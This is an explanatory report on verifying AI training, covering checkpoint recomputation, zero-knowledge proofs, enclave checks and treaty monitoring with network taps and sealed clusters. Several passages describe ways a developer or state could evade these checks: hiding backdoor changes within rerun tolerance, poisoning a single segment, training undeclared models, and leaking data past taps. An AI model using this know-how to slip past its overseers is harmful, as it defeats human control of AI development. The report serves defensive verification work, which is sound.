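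In all these schemes, the developer first commits to its code, settings, data and starting weights. It should also commit to the seed, the number a computer uses to generate the "random" choices in training, such as the starting weights and the order of the data. Choi and colleagues devised a way for the verifier to check that the developer fixed the seed in advance. Without this check, a developer could start with weights it had already trained in secret and pass them off as random.

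During training, the developer saves checkpoints at regular intervals and commits to those too. The stretch between two neighbouring checkpoints is a segment. Storage can become a problem, because a model with 405 billion weights takes up 810 gigabytes at two bytes per weight, and 10,000 such checkpoints would fill 8,100 terabytes. Under *SciCheck* (2026), the developer commits to its checkpoints after each pass through the data, learns which segments the verifier wants, and deletes the rest. This saves disk space, but a verifier with a new suspicion a year later could not check the deleted segments.

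The inspector must choose the segments after the developer has committed to them. *SciCheck* chooses them using a number that does not exist until then, such as the hash of the next block in a public blockchain, so the developer can't predict the choice. *OVIG* (2026) has the developer commit to its checkpoints only when training is over. The developer still can't tailor them to the sample, but it has had the whole run to alter them.

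A trusted machine then loads the checkpoint at the start of each chosen segment and checks it against the commitment. It repeats the training steps with the committed code and data, and measures how far its result is from the developer's next checkpoint. *SciCheck* divides this distance by how far the weights moved during the segment. If the weights moved 10 units and the two results are 0.01 apart, the ratio is 0.1%. A fixed allowance of 0.01 would be far too loose for a segment where the weights moved only 0.02.

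Choi and colleagues assumed that the verifier could see the complete training record, which Shavit had already thought developers were unlikely to allow. But the inspector needs to learn only whether the segments matched, so the developer can keep its secrets if both sides trust the machine that compares them. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) suggests using small computing clusters that both sides can physically secure, though these still need to be built.

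Choi and colleagues also found a test that does not require repeating any training. Models temporarily memorise what they have just seen, so a checkpoint should do unusually well on data from the segment just before it. If a developer lists harmless documents but trained on something else, the checkpoint should not do unusually well on the listed documents. Together with the other checks, the test caught every attack on proof-of-learning that researchers had published by then. It is less useful for finding data that the developer left off the list, because the inspector needs a copy of a document to test for it.

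### How many segments to check

If a fraction f of the segments are false and the inspector checks k of them at random, the chance of finding at least one is

1 − (1 − f)^k

Suppose the record of a training run has 10,000 segments and 1% of them are false. If an inspector checks 300 segments at random, the chance that all of them are accurate is 0.99^300, or about 5%, so the inspector catches the developer about 95% of the time. If only one segment is false, 300 checks find it about 3% of the time.

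| Segments checked, out of 10,000 | 100 false | 10 false | 1 false |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | 95% | 26% | 3% |
| 1,000 | over 99.9% | 65% | 10% |
| 3,000 | over 99.9% | 97% | 30% |

Random checks are therefore very good at enforcing limits on quantity but poor at finding small violations, however serious. A developer that invented half of its training record would have to falsify about half the segments, and seven checks would expose it more than 99% of the time. But a developer that trained on the stolen medical records in only one segment would pass 300 checks 97% of the time. Donaghy and colleagues warn that a few data points can be enough to plant a backdoor. To have a 95% chance of catching a single false segment, the inspector would have to check 9,500 segments, which takes nearly as much computation as repeating the whole run.

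*ReplayAudit* (2026) reports detection rates that almost exactly match the calculated ones. Sampling 5% of the records of a fine-tuning job caught at least one bad record about 5% of the time when the job contained one, about 23% when it contained five and about 41% when it contained ten. The paper estimates that checking every record would take about 20 times as many resources as checking the sample.

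A low chance of detection can still deter a company if the penalty is high enough. If breaking the rule is worth $10 million and the chance of being caught is 3%, the expected loss exceeds the gain only when the fine is above about $330 million. That is within the range of European fines for the largest companies, but a small developer might go bankrupt before paying it.

Inspectors can also improve their chances of catching a violation by checking the data separately from the computation. Comparing the hash of a batch with the committed dataset takes much less computation than repeating the training, so the trusted machine could do this for every segment. It could also search the whole dataset for banned material. To evade both checks, the developer would have to train on something other than the batch it recorded, and inspectors would again have to repeat the right segment to detect this.

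### Why honest reruns disagree

Two training runs with the same code, data and seed can produce different weights even if nobody cheats, because computers round numbers and may add them in a different order each time. Suppose a computer keeps only three digits and has to add 100, 0.4 and 0.4. If it starts with the 100, it gets 100.4, rounds to 100, adds the other 0.4 and rounds to 100 again. If it adds the two small numbers first, it gets 0.8, and then 100.8, which rounds to 101. AI chips keep more digits but still round, and they split long sums among thousands of small processors that may finish in any order.

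*Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* (2026) describes how results can vary between runs when groups of calculations add to the same place in memory in an effectively random order. It found that current software for running finished models rarely works this way, so a model's answers are often exactly repeatable on the same type of chip. Training is harder to repeat exactly, mainly because of the stage that calculates how each weight should change. Types of chip also differ in how often they round and how they handle numbers very close to zero.

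The differences grow as training continues. *Taming Bitwise Behavior in GPU Kernels with Tensor Core* (2026) notes that two runs that differ only in effects this small can produce meaningfully different models. An inspector therefore can't repeat the entire run and expect to get the same weights. Repeating short segments from a shared checkpoint keeps the difference small, but the inspector still has to allow some tolerance, and a developer might hide something within that tolerance.

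*Trusting What You Cannot See* tested how much a cheat could hide. When a model answered questions using 16-bit numbers, malicious changes to its intermediate results could be as small as the normal error between reruns. With 32-bit numbers, that error was three to four orders of magnitude smaller, so the attacks could be distinguished from it. Cheating was easier to detect in training, where planting a backdoor by altering the weights required changes much larger than the rerun error, even with 16-bit numbers.

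Comparing replayed segments with the developer's records offers reassurance about tampering in one place, but a developer might instead push the weights slightly in the same direction in every segment. These pushes would add up, unlike ordinary rounding errors, which tend to cancel out. Because each replay starts from the developer's own checkpoint, no single comparison would show the total.

If training could be repeated exactly, checkers would not need a tolerance. Donaghy and colleagues, at the company Gensyn, fixed the order of every sum, the rounding rules and the sequence of the data, then trained a model with 1.6 billion weights on 48 chips for about four weeks. Anybody can repeat one of its roughly 81,000 training steps on an ordinary computer and get the same result, down to the last bit. Training took about five times as long as with optimised standard software. The project shows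 that exact checking works, but its data and checkpoints are public, so it does not address secrecy.

Exactness takes much less extra computation if the inspector uses the same type of chip as the developer. Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang (2026), in *Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible*, measured a slowdown of 1.6% to 8.2% when they made the training of a model with 7 billion weights repeatable on eight Nvidia H100 chips. The slowdown grew with the length of the text the model processed at once. *DASH* (2026) found that one part of the calculation could slow down by up to 37.9%, and that scheduling the work differently recovered some of the lost speed.

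Developers also have reasons to want repeatable training. *OpGuard*, by Zhou, Zhao and colleagues in a project with TikTok's owner ByteDance, compares runs bit by bit to find faults in production training. *DASH* describes repeatable training as increasingly standard in the industry, and *Taming Bitwise Behavior in GPU Kernels with Tensor Core* reports that the Chinese company DeepSeek made the whole training system for its V4 model repeatable. Inspectors may therefore be able to ask for something companies already do.

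Even then, some honestly reported segments would fail an exact check, because chips occasionally make errors without reporting them. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues estimate between 100 and 1,000 such errors in a run the size of Llama 3.1 405B, a large model from Meta. If the errors were spread evenly over 10,000 segments, an inspector who checked 300 would find roughly 3 to 30 mismatches at an honest company. A dishonest company could also blame its mismatches on faulty chips, and researchers don't yet have a reliable way to distinguish chip errors from cheating.

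### Zero-knowledge proofs of training

Repeating segments of training requires a machine that both sides trust with the weights. With a zero-knowledge proof, the developer does all the computing itself and gives the inspector a file to check. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (2026) explains that such a proof covers every part of each training step: running a batch of data through the model, calculating how to change the weights, and changing them. The developer can then combine the proofs of many steps into one certificate for the whole run.

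The difficulty is that the proofs take a lot of computation to make. Most existing systems turn every calculation into equations over whole numbers, and training involves an enormous number of calculations. *zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) reports that one earlier system, Kaizen, needs 882 seconds to prove one training step of an image-recognition model with 10 million weights. At that rate, 10,000 steps would take 102 days. *A Survey of Zero-Knowledge Proof Based Verifiable Machine Learning* (2025) describes a faster system, zkDL, which takes tens of seconds for a model of similar size.

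Proofs have worked on much larger models only when most of the weights stay fixed. LoRA, a popular form of fine-tuning, leaves the original weights unchanged and trains a small set of extra ones. *VeriLoRA* (2025) proves individual LoRA steps, which takes about 250 seconds per step on a model with 13 billion weights, according to Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues. *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (2025) reports 17 to 31 seconds per step, depending on the number of extra weights, and combines the steps into a final proof that a laptop can check in a fifth of a second. At 17 seconds per step, 10,000 steps would take about two days, which is practical for an important model.

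| System | What it proves | Weights in the model | Time to make the proof |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kaizen | One step of full training | 10 million | 882 seconds |
| zkDL | One step of full training | About 10 million | Tens of seconds |
| VeriLoRA | One step of LoRA fine-tuning | 13 billion, nearly all fixed | About 250 seconds |
| zkLLMPoT | A finished model's score on a short test | 13 billion | 131 seconds (estimate) |

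Developers can also use proofs to answer questions about hidden data. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026), a survey, describes a system called ZkAudit. The developer commits to its dataset and weights and proves that the weights were trained on that dataset. Auditors can later request a calculation on the hidden data, such as a count of records that match a list of stolen medical files. The developer returns the result with a proof that it is correct. A regulator could then enforce a ban on training with such files without reading the dataset, although a simple matching test would miss records that the developer had reworded.

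Liang and colleagues prove only a test result and leave out the training. The developer commits to a checkpoint, the auditor then chooses the test questions, and the developer proves what the checkpoint scored. This is useful where a law requires tests at certain points in training, because the developer can't swap in a safer model after seeing the questions. However, the developer does see them, so the auditor can't reuse them as a secret test. Liang and colleagues got the 131 seconds by benchmarking the main components separately on made-up numbers and adding up the times, not by running a complete proof.

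### The proposal for frontier pre-training

Pre-training is the first stage of training, in which a model learns from a huge amount of text. No existing proof system comes close to handling it for a leading model. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues cite an earlier estimate that proving such a run would take about 500,000 times the resources of the training itself. In June 2026 they proposed a design that they expect to add only 2% to 10% to the resources used for training.

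Before the run, the developer publishes a commitment to its dataset, its starting weights and a precise description of one training step. The inspector picks random examples from the dataset, and the developer proves that it carried out one step on them exactly as described. During the run, the developer's chips hash six intermediate results from every layer of the model at every step. A separate device hashes the data that passes between machines. Without this device, the developer could invent a consistent set of hashes for a run that never took place.

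The inspector can challenge any step. The developer then repeats that step on its own chips and proves that the results agree with the hashes from both sources. The proof imitates the rounding of real AI chips, while earlier systems proved a simplified whole-number version of the calculation. It avoids most of the work by checking only a random sample of the numbers in each large result. With 4,605 checks, the chance of missing an error that affects 1% of the numbers is about 10^-20. But by the same formula as for segments, if only one number in a million is wrong, these checks find it less than 0.5% of the time.

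To show that it stayed within a limit on computation, the developer states its maximum at the start. The proof for each step adds that step's operations to a running total and fails if the total passes the maximum. The inspector learns the number of layers and the approximate size of the model, but not its design. If a developer secretly trained on twice as much data as it declared, seven random checks of the data would reveal it 99% of the time.

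The evidence for this is still thin. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues measured the overhead of making training repeatable on the smaller model and tested some of the hashing and communication, but they only calculated the figures for a model with 405 billion weights. They estimate that proving one full step would take seven hours on 1,024 chips and cost about $14,000. At that rate, proving every step of a 100,000-step run would cost $1.4 billion, 14 times the $100 million they assume for training. They instead propose proving ten full steps and 10,600 smaller pieces, for about $326,000.

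Nobody has yet produced a proof of this kind for a complete training step of a language model, even one with a million weights. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues call producing one their highest-risk milestone and say that failure would force them to redesign the system. It is one of 13 open problems they list, and they hope to have a deployable prototype in about three years.

The design also excludes reinforcement learning, in which a model improves by trial and error after pre-training, and models that use only some of their weights for each word. Both are increasingly important in the most capable systems, so the proposal's title overstates the results. The proposal is a detailed and plausible research plan, but a law that depended on it today would be unenforceable.

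### Checking fine-tuning one block at a time

*Trusting What You Cannot See* describes AFTUNE, a system for customers who pay a company to fine-tune a private model on their data. The customer never sees the weights, and wants to know that the company did the work and added nothing of its own. Because enclaves have little memory, AFTUNE checks the training in pieces.

AFTUNE divides the training into blocks, each covering a few layers of the model for a few steps. The company trains on its normal chips at close to full speed, stores the numbers that enter and leave each block, and sends hashes of them to the customer. Afterwards the customer picks some blocks to check. An enclave in the company's data centre loads each one, checks the hashes, repeats the calculation and reports whether the results agree within a tolerance. The numbers leaving one block must match those entering the next,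 which links the separate checks. The whole model is too big for an enclave on an ordinary processor, but each block is small enough to fit.

In tests, recording the blocks made training 18% to 36% slower for a model with 8 billion weights and 11% to 28% slower for one with 14 billion. Checking one block of the smaller model took between 21 and 76 seconds. A job with 2,048 training examples produced at least 131 gigabytes of records for the smaller model, so one with 100,000 examples would produce more than six terabytes at the same rate.

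The chance of catching a cheat depended heavily on the kind of cheating and on where the customer looked:

| What the company did | Blocks checked | Chance of detection |
|---|---|---|
| Skipped half the training steps | 5%, at random | 99.3% |
| Replaced 10% of the training data | 20%, at random | 35.9% |
| Replaced 10% of the training data | 10% of the blocks that take in data | 97.8% |
| Altered 10% of the weights | 50%, at random | 50.0% |

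The two rows on replaced data show how much targeted checks can help with small violations. Poisoned examples have to enter through the first layers, so the customer can check only those layers. An inspector looking for banned data could use the same shortcut, but would first have to search the developer's own dataset, whereas the customer supplied the data and knows what should be there. Altered weights remain hard to find because the company can confine the change to a few layers at a single step.

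A neutral party could also run the training and record everything as it happens. In *AIBoMGen*, Vandendriessche, Thijsman and colleagues (2026) describe a platform they built that accepts a developer's data and settings, trains the model, and signs a list of hashes linking the inputs to the finished weights. Developers can't run their own code on the platform, which prevents tampering but limits the platform to a few approved types of small model. *Verifiable Training of AI Models* (Aguirre and Millet, 2024) describes an earlier prototype that used a security chip on the server to link the data and code to the resulting weights. The prototype handled only fine-tuning, and no outside party had audited it. Leading developers are unlikely to hand their training to a neutral platform, although a regulator could reasonably require one for small, sensitive jobs such as fine-tuning a medical model.

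### Runs that nobody declared

Recomputation, zero-knowledge proofs and enclave checks all start from what the developer has declared. They can show that a set of weights came from a particular training run and that the run followed the rules, but a developer could pass every check on that run while training a second, undeclared model on other chips.

Undeclared work can also contribute to the declared model. Suppose a law caps the computation in a training run, and a company secretly trains a much larger model to write textbooks for the declared one. The company commits to the textbooks as training data, and the declared run stays under the cap. The records would be accurate but would omit most of the computation behind the declared model's abilities.

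Baker and colleagues distinguish the goal of checking declared uses of computing power from that of ruling out undeclared uses. To rule out undeclared uses, inspectors must account for what all known AI data centres are doing and find any that a company or state has hidden.

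## Sealed computing centres and monitoring devices between rival states

A regulator that doubts a company's account of its computing can ask the cloud provider that rented out the chips. But if the United States and China agreed to cap the computation used to train AI models, neither would believe the other's cloud providers. Cankaya's *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification* is a 2026 working draft from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American nonprofit concerned with the dangers of advanced AI. It plans for the worst case, in which the host government and all its companies conspire to hide violations, while the inspecting government and all its companies conspire to steal the host's secrets.

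Secure enclaves don't solve this problem, because their attestations depend on a chip maker that has to obey its own government. Examining the chip may not reveal tampering, because researchers have built malicious circuits by changing only the impurities in the silicon, which leaves the layout intact and is nearly impossible to detect even with an electron microscope. Human inspectors would raise the same suspicions of spying that damaged the UN's work in Iraq.

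A model's weights are also a national security asset, because a rival's intelligence service could use a copy to help it break into computer networks. A company can sue an auditor who leaks its model, but no court could make a rival's intelligence service return a copy.

Inspectors do have one advantage, because a state that wants to stay in the treaty while breaking it has to avoid detection every time.

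### Taps, sensors, seals and a shared cluster

A network tap copies the data passing through a cable. Stock exchanges already use them, and Deutsche Börse's installation in Frankfurt has 60 devices that capture and timestamp network traffic. In an AI data centre, taps could sit between individual chips, between servers, or where the building connects to the outside world. Taps between chips would capture the most data, but Baker and colleagues warn that installing them would require redesigning cutting-edge parts that are often proprietary. Analysts would also need unencrypted traffic or the host's encryption keys, which could weaken the host's security.

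Analog sensors measure power use, temperature and electromagnetic signals. Busy chips draw more power than idle ones, so these readings give a rough total of the work done.

Tamper-evident enclosures with seals, locks and cameras make it hard to bypass a tap or swap a chip unnoticed. In *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, Petrie and Aarne (2025) suggest borrowing from nuclear treaties, but note that some nuclear seals have reportedly been compromised.

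Baker and colleagues propose analysing the data on a small "trusted cluster" of computers. The inspecting side supplies and secures the machines so that it can trust the results. The host guards the room, watches every cable and checks that nobody leaves with a storage device. It may also line the room with metal to block radio signals. The cluster can take in large amounts of secret data but releases only a short verdict.

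### One training run from declaration to verdict

Suppose the host trains a model on 10,000 chips for 90 days. Before the run, both sides inspect the cabling and install taps on every link between the cluster and the outside world. Cankaya's example instead follows a single request to a finished model, where monitoring a group of a few hundred chips is enough. But training needs a perimeter around the whole cluster, or taps fast enough to keep up with the heavy data traffic between chips.

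The host declares the run and commits to its training records, including the checkpoints, because taps at the perimeter can't see each calculation inside.

The taps hash whatever crosses the perimeter and send the inspectors only the hashes. A splitter, a simple device made of fused glass fibres, gives the host a copy of each tap's output. The host calculates the same hashes from its own records and confirms that nothing else went out. The host's equipment then converts the light signal to electricity and back, which removes any message hidden in the light itself. It can also change the signal's timing to remove messages hidden there. A second splitter lets the inspectors' device check that the host forwarded the hashes unchanged.

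After the run, the inspectors choose hashes and checkpoints at random and send their choice into the sealed cluster over a one-way link. The host must then supply the matching data, and fails the check if the data is missing or doesn't match its hash.

The cluster repeats the chosen pieces of training and compares the results with the host's records. Cankaya wants at least three separate computers to do this, one trusted by each side and one by a third party, with no result released until their outputs match. Each computer can use a fast commercial chip that nobody trusts. A simple, trusted processor gives that chip the inputs but withholds the host's claimed result, so a rigged chip can't copy it.

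The inspectors also have to account for the rest of the chips' time. Running 10,000 chips for 90 days gives 21.6 million chip-hours. If the declared work accounts for 20 million, the missing 1.6 million could run the whole cluster for almost a week. Breakdowns and idle time might explain the gap, in which case the power readings should show idle chips.

If all the records match, the inspectors learn that the run was as declared and stayed under the cap. Otherwise, the cluster identifies the suspicious hashes, but not whether the cause was cheating by the host or a chip error. Treating every mismatch as a violation would soon wreck the treaty, so Cankaya says the two sides must agree in advance how to investigate mismatches, but leaves the procedure for others to design.

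### Six layers of verification

Baker and colleagues describe six largely independent "layers" of verification, each of which could in principle check a whole agreement, from declared training runs to hidden chips. Because a cheating state will look for the task that inspectors do worst, a layer's weakest check determines how well it works.

| Layer | What it sees | What it might leak |
|---|---|---|
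| Security features inside AI chips | The code and data each chip runs | Model secrets, if someone breaks the chip's protections |
| Network taps | Data passing between chips or servers | The same data, if a tap contains a hidden transmitter |
| Analog sensors | Power use, temperature and electromagnetic signals | Details of the work, or whatever a rigged sensor picks up |
| Whistleblower programmes | What employees choose to report | Secrets unrelated to the violation |
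| Interviews | What employees reveal by accident or contradiction | Secrets, if the questions stray from the agreed subject |
| National intelligence | Whatever spies and hackers can find | Anything they find, since the host has agreed no limits |

Features built into the chips offer the fullest view, but their security record is poor. Intel counted 55 vulnerabilities found in 2024 in its own and AMD's built-in protections. Replacing four million insecure AI chips at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion. Taps and sensors can be added to existing chips, but precise measurements might require one device per chip, which would mean millions of devices.

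The other three layers rely on people because human sources can provide evidence before the technology is ready, and a large violation needs many accomplices. Meta named 529 contributors to its Llama 3 models, and Google named 1,254 for Gemini. Staff could also report attempts to defeat the hardware, since secretly altering a chip's design, for example, would normally involve several levels of approval at the manufacturer.

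A government could still restrict a secret project to a few loyal people, and AI is making that easier by reducing the need for engineers. In June 2026, Anthropic reported that its Claude models were writing most of the code added to its codebase (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). Baker and colleagues point out that people may still build and maintain the data centres. But these workers could reveal less than the engineers AI replaces, since an electrician may know that a data centre is busy without knowing what model it is training.

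Researchers disagree about how far an agreement can rely on human sources. Scher and Thiergart, in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2024), think whistleblower programmes and interviews are likely to be effective. Harack, Trager and colleagues, in the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's report *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025), think they are less suitable as the main means of verification. The Oxford view seems safer for a treaty between rivals, since informers may face prison or worse.

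### Finding computation that nobody declared

Scher and Thiergart recommend tracking chips from the factory rather than searching for secret data centres. Only a few companies can make advanced AI chips, while developers can increasingly spread one training run across many buildings. Baker and colleagues describe a scheme in which inspectors would check the location and owner of randomly chosen chips from manufacture to destruction. Chips already in circulation are harder to trace.

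Satellite images, including infrared, would help find large sites. A state could hide a data centre underwater, but few companies know how to build one there, and their employees might reveal it.

Inspectors could check for hidden work inside a declared data centre by filling the machines' memory with random data and then asking for random pieces of it. A machine holding a secret model wouldn't have room for all the data. It might fetch the missing pieces from another machine, but that would take one or two microseconds instead of about a tenth of one. Cankaya estimates that filling the main memory of a group of machines would take tens of minutes and filling their disks would take hours, but knows of no demonstration that inspectors can tell one server's memory from another's by timing answers over a network.

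Another method makes violations harder instead of detecting them. Inspectors could divide a data centre into groups of, say, 128 chips, with fast connections inside each group and very slow ones between groups. The chips could still run models to answer users' questions, but the groups could not efficiently train a large model together. Scher and Thiergart think this would need only minor changes to existing technology and no access to the host's code.

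The host might also smuggle data past the taps, for example by radio or through the power lines. Cankaya considers it much more realistic to limit such leaks to less than a few kilobits a second than to stop them. At one kilobit a second, a one-terabyte model would take about 250 years to leak out. But that rate is enough for about 125 characters of text a second, so the limit is much better at containing a trained model than at preventing its secret use.

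All these checks leave a margin of error, which matters more as data centres grow. A 5% error could hide 500 chips in a data centre with 10,000, or 5,000 in one with 100,000. Baker and colleagues define large-scale AI as using thousands of chips for several months, so the error could conceal a large-scale project in the bigger data centre.

### How soon the proposals could work

Harack and colleagues judge that states can verify some AI agreements with existing hardware, such as a promise to pool resources in a joint project. States can also verify deals to share chips or knowledge, if the giver accepts the risk of misuse. Rules on what data centres compute are not verifiable today, but Harack and colleagues expect this could change after five years of serious effort. AI-enabled weapons would remain very difficult to verify even then.

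In the Oxford design, evidence goes to a neutral data centre that the parties build and guard together. The evidence could come from enclave features in existing chips or from new network devices. Harack and colleagues say the network devices might take only several months to design, build and deploy, while new features inside chips would take several years. The shorter estimate covers only the devices. They still want a roadmap for the data centre and say many questions remain about the cost and difficulty of using network devices at scale.

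*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) describes a flexible hardware-enabled guarantee, or flexHEG, as a sealed box containing an AI chip and a second processor that monitors it. The second processor's design would be openly published. The monitoring processors would issue signed receipts for the chips' work and add them together. Inspectors might then learn that a model used less than a certain amount of computation, without seeing the exact figure or the model's design. If someone opened the box, it would erase its secret keys and could permanently disable the chip.

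Petrie and Aarne estimated in April 2025 that an independent project costing $10 million to $100 million could lead to deployment in two to four years, if the parts were easy to add to existing equipment. If manufacturers had to build the parts into new chips, those chips would take 3.7 to 7.9 years to replace the old ones at the forefront of AI development. A manufacturer that started in January 2027 would complete that replacement between late 2030 and late 2034. Petrie and Aarne had hoped for large-scale deployment by 2027.

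The main technical obstacles are physically securing the devices and developing software that can check complicated work. FlexHEGs also can't detect a user's intentions. When a model searches for software flaws, the computation looks the same whether the user plans to repair them or exploit them. FlexHEGs were originally meant to enforce rules by themselves and never report to anyone. Petrie and colleagues concluded that early versions could not achieve this and would probably need occasional inspections and a register of owners and locations.

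Cankaya requires a design that states could install within weeks or months, for less than 10% of the cost of the monitored hardware and ideally less than 1%. The MIRI draft mostly uses existing parts, which avoids the long wait for new chips, and it needs no processor that both sides trust. But nobody has built the specialised circuit it needs to remove hidden messages from network traffic. The draft also doesn't settle how to power the sealed cluster securely or how a device can raise an alarm that the host can't block. Cankaya calls the draft's section on threats underdeveloped and asks security experts to correct it.

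### Spying devices and concentrated secrets

A monitoring device inside a rival's data centre could conceal a bug. Baker and colleagues suggest that both sides use the same simple, openly published designs, much as Britain and Norway jointly developed their warhead detector. The host could scan every device, take some apart and limit what they transmit. Cankaya's taps offer better protection than a joint design because the host sees everything they send and can calculate what they should send. A hidden radio would evade that check, but the host controls the building and can search for signals.

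The sealed cluster is more dangerous because it works on secrets in readable form. The inspectors' computer could be programmed to cause a fault, and the resulting delay or missing verdict would reveal one bit of information. That is far too little to steal a one-terabyte model, which contains eight trillion bits, but it is enough to answer a yes-or-no question, such as whether the training data includes a particular weapon design. Cankaya proposes agreeing on a maximum number of faults and investigating if there are more.

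A shared data centre would also gather several countries' secrets in one place, where a single attack could expose them all. Cankaya would prefer a sealed cluster inside each of the host's data centres, perhaps as small as three racks, so that sensitive data never leaves the building, even in encrypted form. This replaces one large target with many smaller ones to guard. Checking only random samples exposes less data, but it helps less with training, because even one checkpoint is a complete copy of the model. Local clusters therefore seem better for training records, provided both sides have the resources to guard them properly.

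Another fear about FlexHEGs is that a device that can switch off a chip gives power to whoever controls the device. Petrie and colleagues reply that states could use the devices only for verification, or require several major powers to approve every rule. The first option is much safer for a country that depends on imported chips, because that country might not be among the powers that vote.

The most basic objection is that no complete system exists. Baker and colleagues found plausible answers to every problem they identified, but they expect that evading the technical layers will remain possible until research and infrastructure advance substantially. Scher and Thiergart reply that governments can often compensate for missing technology by allowing more physical inspection. They may be right in an emergency, but rivals resist close physical inspection more than any other measure.

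### Pilots and the request for pacing tools

Engineers have begun to build parts of these systems. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś et al., April 2026) presents a design for taps that hash everything entering or leaving a data centre. In *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development*, the British engineering firm Amodo describes its work on a pilot that combines taps with recomputation on one rack of Nvidia H200 chips. A pilot on one rack can test whether the parts work together, but not whether they would catch cheating by a government that controls the building.

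The start-up Lucid Computing is preparing a tougher test, described in its paper *Building an adversarial testbed for AI verification in Europe*. Equipment will be installed in a working cluster, and an independent team will try to defeat the equipment. Lucid won't see the team's plans in advance, and the results will be published even if the equipment fails. The test might check a claim that a cluster only ran finished models during a certain period and trained nothing.

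Developers have also asked governments for help. On 28 July 2026, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies, including Dario Amodei of Anthropic and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta, published a statement called "Pacing the Frontier". They warned that AI systems might soon improve their successors faster than people could understand or control. They wrote that the world "lacks the technical and governance tools to deliberately pace frontier-wide progress" and asked the US government to support an international effort to develop those tools. *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, by thezvi, quotes most of the statement.

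The signatories did not ask any company to slow down immediately. Nolan reported that experts considered neutral verification necessary because a company that slowed down alone could fall behind less cautious rivals. The next day, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said he had talked with White House officials about the need to slow AI development and that OpenAI had helped shape the statement's wording, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026).

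In *The UK's next AI bet should be AI verification*, Amodo's head, who blogs as tomsmilton, calls for Britain to take the lead and urges the government to join existing projects through its AI Security Institute. The post acknowledges that Amodo would benefit. Britain's research funding agency, ARIA, has already paid for some of the groundwork by commissioning the flexHEG reports.

The companies could also start pilots without a treaty. Baker and colleagues list voluntary corporate commitments as one way to do this. A developer could let an independent team install taps around part of a working data centre. The developer could then run a secret training job there and see whether the team finds it.
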